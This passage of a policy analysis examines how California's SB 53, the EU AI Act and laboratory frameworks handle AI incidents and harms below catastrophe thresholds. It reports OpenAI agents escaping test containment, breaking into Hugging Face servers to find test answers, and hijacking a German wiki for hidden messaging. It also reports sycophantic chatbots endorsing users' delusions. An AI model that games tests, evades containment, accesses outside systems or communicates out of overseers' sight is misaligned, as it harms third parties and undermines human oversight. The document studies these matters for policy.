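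Legislators added the requirement of actual injury late in the bill's passage. In July 2025, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) gave the theft of sensitive technical details as an example of what companies would have to report. Under the enacted law, stealing a model's weights counts in the first category only if somebody gets hurt. Winshell (2025) reports in the San Francisco Public Press article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the September amendments limited whistleblowers' protection to four types of incident, three of which require that death or injury has already happened. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents identically, so their laws have the same gap.

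Senator Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered his law, SB 53, strong but that more work remained. In September he told Mission Local, "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047", the bill Governor Newsom had vetoed, because it contained several grounds for requiring a report. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

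Even if OpenAI had been required to report the breach, California would have learned little from the report. A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI's deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after it voluntarily published a longer account. The public wouldn't have seen the report, since SB 53 exempts such reports from the state's public records law and provides only for anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

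A rule that covered what the internal team noticed in late May might have made more difference. A fifteen-day deadline would have fallen around mid-June, nearly a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The report might have changed nothing, but someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents were doing and decide whether it mattered.

### The European duty to report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

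- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU AI Act, a single death is enough to make an incident serious, and property damage has no minimum figure. This threshold is far lower than SB 53's for a catastrophe that has occurred, but DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many terms undefined or vague. The Hugging Face breach might count as serious harm to property, or as an infringement of rights if the private data included personal information. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, fits the breach better. It sets deadlines of five days for reporting cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for reporting the other serious harms, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident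 report on the hijacked German wiki*.

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act applied to the incident at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the breach outside the reporting duty, because the model chiefly responsible was unreleased and the test was internal. However, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) describes a debate over what happens when a supposedly contained test affects real systems.

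In the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already put on the market, took part in the attack, which supports this view. If the unreleased research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued more easily that the Act's duties had not yet begun. It would be odd for the duty to report a break-in to depend on whether a released model also took part, since the victim suffers the same harm either way.

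OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but whether it reported lesser incidents is less clear. In one, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to exchange messages, making about 18,000 posts. The Next Web reports that the European Commission confirmed receiving a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when OpenAI had sent it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says OpenAI did not report the wiki incident or a separate one in which its agents used a software registry called RubyGems. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting its reporting duty fairly narrowly.

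By October the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission can now fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so its reading of the testing exemption will matter a lot.

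### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI's proposal, quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, defines such an incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

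By using the word "could", the proposal drops the requirement that somebody has already been hurt, and it would plainly cover the Hugging Face breach. But it fits that breach so closely that it might miss other kinds of incident. Agents that take over an abandoned wiki may compromise nothing confidential, and agents that escape their restrictions but stay inside OpenAI's own network have not affected a third party.

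OpenAI may have mixed motives for asking California for more regulation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who thinks the request could help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller rivals would find the safeguards harder to afford. OpenAI says its own safeguards have come at "great cost and delays to frontier research". A rule that benefits the company proposing it can still be good, but the possible benefit to OpenAI is a reason for legislators to write the definition themselves.

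No amendment to SB 53 appears to have followed. Nair (2026) reports that on 9 September OpenAI endorsed four other Californian bills, which covered independent risk assessments, standards for AI auditors, child safety and biological threats. Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois had by then called for an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). In November *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others, still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the things California needed to do.

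### Near misses as evidence about catastrophe

The Hugging Face breach did little damage partly because the models were looking for the answers to a test. If they had searched for those answers on a hospital's servers, much the same conduct might have put patients at risk. A rule based on injuries would treat the two cases very differently, although they provide similar evidence about whether OpenAI could control its models.

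As an invented example, suppose that before July an official thought there was a one in ten chance that frontier models would break out of a test and attack an outside company unprompted. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 2 per cent if models behave like this and 0.01 per cent if they don't. The official's overall estimate would be about 0.2 per cent (0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.01%). On learning of the breach, the official should raise it to 2 per cent, nearly ten times higher, before allowing for any new safeguards. This increase does not depend on how much damage was done to Hugging Face.

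How far anyone should revise an estimate depends on the details of the incident. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and set them extremely hard problems. The test contained 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident came from those 198. Few customers would put a model in that position, so the breach is weaker evidence about ordinary use than about testing inside laboratories. Arnold and Llerena list other things that outsiders would need to know, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had, and how long OpenAI took to notice, but California's short form has no questions about them.

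OpenAI voluntarily answered some of these questions, but on its own terms. Its agreement with METR and Redwood Research limited their review to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated. Other companies may have had similar incidents without disclosing them. In July, KQED noted, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly reported that models had escaped containment. Meta later disclosed an incident of its own.

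SB 53's reporting rule is poorly designed for gathering evidence, because a disaster that kills more than 50 people will usually be public long before a report is due. Events that could alert officials beforehand are reportable only under the fourth category, which requires a developer to decide first whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophe has become more likely. Arnold and Llerena object that often only an investigation can answer these questions, and the report ought to start that investigation.

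### The cost of wider reporting

If developers had to report every near miss, a state office receiving the reports would probably miss the ones that mattered. Models cheat on tests very often, and OpenAI says they mostly take simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website. Küsters points out that a warning sign loses its practical value when it turns up across millions of runs. If a monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand of ten million runs, it produces 10,000 false alarms. If it also flags 20 real incidents, they make up about 0.2 per cent of everything flagged.

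Companies might also become less forthcoming. Laseter, quoted in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), warns that regulations which accidentally discourage voluntary reporting could leave both government and industry knowing less. A company that expects each report to bring a fine or bad press has a reason not to look hard for incidents. Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger where the duty to report depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standard, since a company could avoid reporting by assessing less.

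These are good arguments against reporting everything, but they don't justify waiting for injuries. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security. They would limit the burden by accepting a brief notice first and details later, letting companies combine and anonymise less urgent reports, and requiring the most demanding disclosures only for a narrower set of events. An agency could adjust the list as some kinds of incident became familiar.

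A simple trigger for reporting would be a model getting into an outside organisation's systems without authorisation. Staff could apply it without deciding whether the model meant to deceive anyone. It would cover the Hugging Face incident but not a model that looks up an answer on a public website. It would not cover the messages and forbidden internet access of late May, so a second trigger for escapes from containment inside the company would be worth the extra paperwork.

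Neither trigger works if the developer doesn't notice what its models have done. Outside researchers discovered the takeover of the German wiki, and Hugging Face detected the attack on its servers before OpenAI did. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to review their reports, only those from developers.

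## Harms that catastrophe definitions leave out

California did not count the Hugging Face breach as a critical safety incident, largely because nobody was hurt. Other AI systems have hurt people badly in ways that most definitions of catastrophe leave out. Some of these harms kill too few people at once. Others involve neither death nor financial loss, result from lawful government action, or build up over thousands of separate incidents. More than one of these reasons often applies to the same case.

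### Suicides and delusions linked to chatbots

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide at 16 after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025), his family's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how severe the conversations had become but did not end them. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). Before the Raine lawsuit, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.ai, a chatbot company, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III.

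A chatbot may also do harm because nobody who could help finds out what a user has told it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst. Before her death, she confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend.

Nobody knows how many such deaths there have been, but OpenAI has estimated how many users show signs of crisis in a typical week. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15 per cent of active users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At the 800 million weekly users reported in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, these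 percentages come to about 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so the groups may have grown.

The fact that these people showed signs of crisis doesn't mean that ChatGPT harmed them. Among 800 million users, many would be in crisis even if the chatbot had no effect, and some may be better off for having talked to it. OpenAI also warns that because such conversations are rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the estimates considerably.

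*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, or whose families did. One of them died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed markers of sycophancy, and in 21.2 per cent the chatbot presented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. The researchers looked for people who had been harmed and found many of them through a support group, so the percentages can't be applied to ordinary users.

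Chat logs can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. This lack of proof matters a great deal in a lawsuit but less to a developer deciding whether a product is safe, because the developer can reduce a plausible risk before anyone has proved past harm.

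Newer models do better with the same conversations, but the problem remains. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 excerpts from such logs to a range of models and scored their replies. The original chatbots had shown delusion-linked behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, in 86.2 per cent of the scored replies. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, did so in 15.6 per cent. All the models still showed some of the harmful behaviours, and long conversations made several of them worse. With 350 earlier messages added to the conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent.

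A single suicide is far below the casualty thresholds in SB 53 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Even if SB 53's threshold were one death, the law would not cover a suicide that followed a chatbot's encouragement of a delusion, because the chatbot would not have helped to build a weapon, committed one of the crimes the law lists without human supervision, or (on most readings) evaded anyone's control.

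### Harms other than death and financial loss

In early 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. SB 53 defines a catastrophe by deaths, serious injuries and damage to property. Unless a court takes "serious injury" to include psychological injury, a sexualised image made without consent is none of these, so no number of such images would meet the definition, even if the threshold were lowered.

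Discrimination and breaches of privacy pose the same difficulty. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists both among AI's social risks and cites earlier research on each. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm estimated how ill patients were from the cost of their past treatment. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, it rated the Black patients as healthier. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce passages of its training text that included people's names and contact details.

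Both systems were far less capable than today's frontier models, so a defender of frontier laws could fairly reply that laws about the most capable models are poorly suited to regulating a hospital's old scoring formula. That is a good reason to write other laws as well, but the reply doesn't apply to Grok, which is a frontier company's product. It also doesn't justify calling a frontier model safe when it makes the same mistakes as the hospitals' formula.

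### Lawful government use

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, whatever its consequences. Suppose the US military uses a frontier model to pick targets, the model mistakes a wedding party for a military convoy, and 80 civilians die. If the operation was lawful, the risk of such an event is not a catastrophic risk under the act, even though the number of deaths exceeds the act's threshold and the model may have made the decisive error.

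Kasirzadeh cites the documented case of PRISM, the US National Security Agency's programme for collecting data from internet companies, which became public in 2013. PRISM predates frontier models, and the government defended it as lawful. A successor that used a frontier model to read and sort everyone's messages could change the relationship between citizens and the state without killing anyone. SB 53 would not cover it, both because it would count as lawful federal activity and because of the kind of harm involved.

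California has practical reasons for this exclusion, since a state has little power over the national armed forces, and other laws govern war and surveillance. But the exclusion reflects who has authority over these harms and doesn't make them less likely or less serious. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that countries in an arms race have strong incentives to develop military AI for speed and lethality, and that meaningful human oversight becomes impractical as these systems grow more complex. If so, California is excluding an area where the risk is growing.

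### Harm from one model in many separate incidents

The delusion cases in Moore and colleagues' chat logs happened to different people in different places. They would presumably count as separate incidents under SB 53 and under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which uses the same single-incident wording. Yet 89.5 per cent of the chatbot messages in those logs came from GPT-4o, partly because it was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year. One company's choices about one model therefore affected nearly all of these conversations.

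OpenAI estimates that a single update in October 2025 reduced poor responses in conversations of this kind by 65 to 80 per cent across all users of the updated model. A mistake in an update could increase them just as quickly. Car safety regulators treat a faulty brake design as one defect even if it causes forty separate crashes. Under a similar rule for AI, regulators would look for a common cause across incidents.

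The European definition of systemic risk leaves room for most of these harms, although the developer decides which of them are systemic.

| Harm | California's SB 53 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | EU definition of systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide after conversations with a chatbot | Outside: too few casualties per incident, and none of the listed kinds of conduct | Outside: far below thousands of casualties | Possible: the Code of Practice suggests mental health |
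| Sexualised images of real people | Outside: no death or property damage | Outside: no death or large economic damage | Possible, as a risk to fundamental rights |
| Biased decisions | Outside: no death or property damage in most cases | Outside unless the damage is enormous | Possible: the Code suggests non-discrimination |
| Leaks of personal data | Outside unless one incident of a listed kind costs more than $1 billion | Outside unless the damage is enormous | Possible: the Code suggests privacy |
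| Harm from military use | Outside if the activity is federal and lawful | Possible: the definition of severe harm makes no exception for governments | Outside if the system's purpose is exclusively military |

### Two risks with the same expected number of deaths

Two AI systems can have the same expected number of deaths but differ in how concentrated those deaths are. Suppose a billion people use one system, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of dying because of something it does. The expected number of deaths is 100 a year (1,000,000,000 × 0.0000001). Suppose a second system harms nobody in ordinary use but has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing an event that kills 10,000 people. Its expected number of deaths is also 100 a year (0.01 × 10,000).

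Only the second system poses the kind of harm that the definitions of catastrophe cover. Its one event would exceed the casualty thresholds in SB 53 and in both of OpenAI's frameworks. No single incident involving the first system would reach any of these thresholds, even if a bad update made the system ten times deadlier, killing 1,000 people a year.

The two systems have the same average death toll, but their records would probably look very different. If the deaths from the first system are independent, it will kill between about 80 and 120 people in nearly every year, and around 1,000 over a decade. The second system has a 90 per cent chance of killing no one over the decade (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Judged by their records, the second system would usually look safer, which is one reason for having special rules about catastrophe.

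### The case for narrow definitions

Irreversibility is the most familiar reason for treating catastrophe separately. Every death is irreversible, but a society can usually recover from 100 deaths, while a large enough disaster could leave nobody to recover. A yearly chance of one in 80 million of killing all eight billion people also comes to 100 expected deaths. Many people would consider it worse than either risk in the example, because extinction would also prevent everything that later generations might have done. This argument is strong for the "existential threats" in Anthropic's policy but weak for a disaster that kills 51 people, so it can't explain why SB 53 puts its threshold there.

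Learning from experience is also much harder with rare disasters. If the first system's developer investigates the first year's deaths and reduces the risk by 65 per cent, the expected toll over the decade falls from 1,000 to 415 (100 in the first year and 35 in each of the next nine). The second system's developer has almost nothing to learn from. An official who starts out thinking that the system's yearly risk of disaster is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent should, after ten years without one, still put the chance of the higher figure at about 48 per cent. Rules about such risks therefore have to work before accidents provide any evidence.

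This is probably the best argument for separate rules, but it assumes somebody is studying the smaller harms. If no rule requires developers to look for those harms or report them, the chance to learn from them is lost. OpenAI chose to measure them and publish its estimates.

Losses that come all at once do more damage than the same losses spread out. Ten thousand casualties spread across the world over a century would not overwhelm hospitals, but the same number in one city at once would, and some patients would die who could otherwise have been saved. Similarly, insurers can cover independent accidents from steady premiums but can go bankrupt when all their customers claim together. Harm to chatbot users is less independent than it seems, because a faulty update reaches everyone at once. A developer therefore can't count on next year's toll resembling this year's.

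Companies and regulators also have limited time, and a framework that covered rude replies as well as biological weapons might become a long checklist that nobody took seriously. Anthropic says its policy is not meant to be comprehensive and that it wants to keep the document focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. This argument is stronger for a small state office than for the developers, because SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford separate teams to work on weapons and self-harm.

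The harms covered by narrow definitions also seem easier to measure. Testers can check whether a model can break into a browser, but a chatbot's effect on suicide is very hard to isolate. Roughly nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, about 90,000 of a billion users would die by suicide in an average year. An extra 100 deaths would raise the total by about 0.1 per cent, too little to detect in ordinary mortality statistics. Even individual replies are difficult to judge. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI, they agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

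The browser test measures a skill, but nobody has measured the yearly chance that somebody will use it to kill 10,000 people. Any figure would be a guess based on a few imagined attacks. With chatbots, researchers can study real victims and conversations, and they have a test that can compare models. Developers know more about what causes harm from chatbots, even if they can't count the deaths precisely.

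These arguments justify giving catastrophe its own tests and much stricter precautions, and some justify dealing with it first, but none shows that the other 100 deaths are tolerable. A company that relied on them to call the first system safe would be confusing which risks to address first with how much risk people should accept.

### Accumulative risk

Small harms may also make a catastrophe more likely. If they do, a framework that ignores them could fail at preventing catastrophe itself.

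Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. In the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt. A superintelligent system with the wrong goal takes control of computers, factories and power supplies, and each gain helps it make the next. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, likewise reserves the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event rather than several events that are bad only when added together. SB 53's single-incident rule sets a similar restriction at a much lower level of harm.

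On the accumulative hypothesis, the catastrophe develops in stages:

1. Many different AI systems cause local disruptions, none of which threatens civilisation.
2. The disruptions spread through parts of society that depend on each other, such as markets, governments and the armed forces.
3. They make each other worse. For example, people who no longer trust the news are harder to organise in an economic crisis.
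4. Society gradually loses its ability to correct itself.
5. A triggering event that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Convincing fakes have wrecked public debate, governments watch everyone, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

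A calculation with invented numbers shows how the argument could work. Suppose a shock with a severity of at least 10 happens once in 1,000 years, and one with a severity of at least 5 happens once in 50 years. A society that can absorb anything below 10 has a one-in-1,000 chance of collapse each year. If small harms wear down its resilience until it can absorb only shocks below 5, the chance rises to one in 50. The risk is now twenty times higher even though shocks are no more common, so a company that worked only on preventing shocks would have missed the increase.

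The definitions leave out most of the harms that weaken society in Kasirzadeh's scenario, including discrimination, loss of privacy and government surveillance. In the earlier notation, these harms are outside C, but they can raise the probability of harms inside it. The cyberattack at the end of the scenario might well count as a catastrophe under SB 53, but by then a law about cyberattacks would be too late to restore trust or jobs.

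Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one place can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. This supports the claim that a collapse could spread widely, but not that it would be permanent. The pandemic is poor evidence for permanence, since most economies recovered from the initial shock within a few years, and the same connections that spread the disease also spread the vaccines.

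She also answers the objection that the process is too complex to track or predict. She thinks the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring different parts of society for warning signs and critical thresholds, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She would combine this with central oversight of the most advanced AI, but concedes that finding early warning signals remains an open problem. For now, the hypothesis is a plausible account of how small harms could matter more than they seem to, with no estimate of how likely this is.

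### Gradual disempowerment

A related argument does without a triggering event. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, contend that people could permanently lose control of their own civilisation even if AI improves steadily, with no sudden jump in ability and no coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power. They set out six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
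2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human labour and thought to function.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to others, since economic power can buy political influence, which can bring more economic power.
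6. If enough institutions drift in this way, people become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually be unable to meet their basic needs.

A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. One that gets its revenue mainly from taxes on AI companies has much less reason to, even if it still holds elections. The same reasoning applies to armies. A general who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, but automated weapons might not refuse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* discusses whether military AI can leave room for this kind of disobedience.

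Competition drives the process. A company that insists on careful human supervision may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a worker who expects automation has less reason to spend years learning a skill. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with other people who use AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. These human-AI teams could win if they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less faithfully.

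People could live comfortably for much of the time they are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative" form of disempowerment, in which people grow richer in absolute terms but their share of ownership and decision-making shrinks. Economic growth could hide this change. In the "absolute" form, people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Greater use of AI doesn't by itself prove that either is happening. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules. Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it.

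*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of legal company for AI agents, replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could redistribute the gains from automation, especially to people who lose their jobs. This sensibly answers the economic part of the argument as long as votes still count. But the right to vote doesn't settle the matter, because Kulveit and colleagues list voting among the controls that could weaken, and plenty of governments have held elections without giving voters much influence.

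*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues for extending current trends while leaving out the conflict that such large changes would provoke. Jedlička argues that both accounts include feedback that increases the risk but none that limits it. Borrowing a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, Jedlička says that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. They organise, form movements and reject technologies, in response to what they expect from AI as well as what it actually does.

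The criticism is largely right about how the two accounts are structured. Kasirzadeh does include resistance to surveillance, but in her scenario it leads governments to watch people even more closely. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and answer "not necessarily", because companies that profit from replacing workers would use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion. That is a reason to expect weak resistance, but it isn't strong enough to rule out a successful backlash.

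Jedlička instead thinks the most serious disruption may come from society's reaction to the expected arrival of very advanced AI, possibly before it arrives. A violent conflict over automation might prevent gradual disempowerment and still be a disaster, and no laboratory would have predicted it from a capability test.

Kulveit and colleagues argue convincingly that human influence depends partly on human usefulness, and that aligning each AI system with its developer's intentions would not be enough to preserve it. Their case that the loss of influence would be permanent is weaker, because it requires every correction to fail, in every major country, for as long as it matters. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, but the lack of a plan in 2025 is limited evidence about what people will do once they feel the effects.

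### The reach of current frameworks

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate catastrophic risks. Laboratories' capability tests typically cover the sudden kind, along with weapons and cyberattacks, but not the gradual kind.

Anthropic's policy comes closest to covering gradual harm, since it counts the destabilisation of global systems as catastrophic, and that could in principle happen slowly. But its threshold for automated research concerns "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", and the word "rapid" excludes most of what Kulveit and colleagues describe. In practice, Anthropic applies an even narrower test, under which a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles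 in speed and automation is a plausible cause. A model that gradually replaced accountants, teachers and civil servants would not reach the threshold on those grounds.

The protections Anthropic recommends at that threshold deal with theft, misuse and AI systems with dangerous goals. They also cover insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", which would help against a small group trying to use AI to take power. They would do little about a loss of influence caused by millions of lawful decisions to buy AI services.

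Another of Anthropic's thresholds does cover more than immediate damage. It includes sabotage by an AI system that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". This resembles the reasoning behind accumulative risk, because the sabotage itself need not kill anyone. But the threshold covers only sabotage, while Kasirzadeh's small harms can come from systems that work as their owners intended.

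OpenAI's fifth criterion might not exclude gradual disempowerment, even though it is slow, because a permanent loss of control could not be remedied. The measurability criterion is a bigger obstacle, because nobody has a test for gradual disempowerment that a laboratory could run on a model in the week before its release. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but notes that any score involves judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

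Testing one model at a time may not detect gradual disempowerment, which would result from how thousands of organisations use many models, each of which might pass every existing test. Another competent accounting assistant adds almost nothing to the risk, so a developer that measures only the risk its own model adds could truthfully report almost none at every release. Useful measurements would instead cover society as a whole, for example how much income people earn from work, or whether voters can still reverse a decision to automate a public service.

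Governments are better placed than AI companies to collect most of these figures and to act on them. A company can't decide alone how much of an economy should depend on human labour, and few people would want it to. But the companies know which tasks their customers hand over to AI and how often a person still checks the result. A government would need that information to notice the change while it could still be reversed.

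## Liability and the other laws that cover the remaining harms

Defenders of a narrow frontier law usually argue that other laws cover the harms it leaves out, such as those from biased hiring software. California's legislature wrote SB 53 to work alongside such laws. According to the text that AGORA reproduces, SB 53's duties add to those in other laws and relieve nobody of them.

The defence holds only if a relevant law binds the company that built the model as well as the hospital or employer that uses it, and if somebody can enforce that law.

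### Rules for harms below the catastrophe thresholds

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to "companion chatbots", which give human-like answers and can meet a person's social needs over many conversations. The operator must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

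SB 243 addresses self-harm, one of the worst harms that SB 53 leaves out, and gives victims a right to sue. But it doesn't set a standard for how well the required protocol must work. The dispute over Adam Raine's death suggests that a chatbot can make every required referral while the rest of the conversation gets worse. The protocol also doesn't cover a user who becomes convinced that his neighbours are spies but never mentions suicide.

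The main federal law on sexualised images is the Take It Down Act of 2025. It criminalises knowingly publishing intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Because the Act targets the people who publish images and the platforms that host them, it is much harder to apply to a company whose model generates an image privately for one user.

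In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and mental well-being. The European Commission opened an investigation of X under this law in January 2026 over Grok's images. The law covers X because the platform has tens of millions of European users. It applies less clearly to a stand-alone chatbot, since it mainly regulates services that host or search other people's content.

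US discrimination law applies to hiring tests whether a person or an algorithm does the scoring. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer may not use a test that screens out one racial group disproportionately unless the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. It is harder to hold the algorithm's developer liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in 2024 let a job applicant sue a software supplier on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. That theory works reasonably well against a firm that screens applicants, but less well against a company that sells a general-purpose model that somebody else builds into a screening tool.

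The EU AI Act has duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, that are separate from its rules on systemic risk. These duties cover data quality, human oversight and accuracy. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most of them to as late as December 2027.

Privacy protection depends heavily on where the victim lives. The EU's data protection regulation covers personal data even if it is already public. California's privacy law excludes much publicly available information, and the United States has no general federal privacy statute. If a model repeats their phone number from an old web page, a resident of Paris has rights that a resident of Los Angeles may lack.

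Existing law barely covers harms from military use. The laws of war bind governments, but the US government is immune from claims arising out of combat. The Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) also gives its suppliers a defence if they built equipment to the government's specifications and warned it of dangers they knew about. If a model picked the wrong target, the survivors would probably have nobody to sue.

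Gradual disempowerment is an even clearer gap. A lawsuit needs an injured person, a defendant, and a causal link between them, and a citizen whose vote slowly comes to matter less has none of these. Tax, labour and competition law could all slow the process, but none of them requires AI companies to watch for it.

| Harm | Main rules | Who has to comply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and delusions linked to chatbots | California's SB 243; negligence and product liability | Operators and developers | A standard for how well protocols must work; specific rules on delusions |
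| Sexualised images of real people | Take It Down Act; EU Digital Services Act | People who publish images; platforms | Duties on the company whose model makes an image for private use |
| Biased decisions | Civil rights law; EU rules for high-risk systems | Employers, lenders and hospitals; in the EU also the system's provider | Clear duties on whoever built the underlying model |
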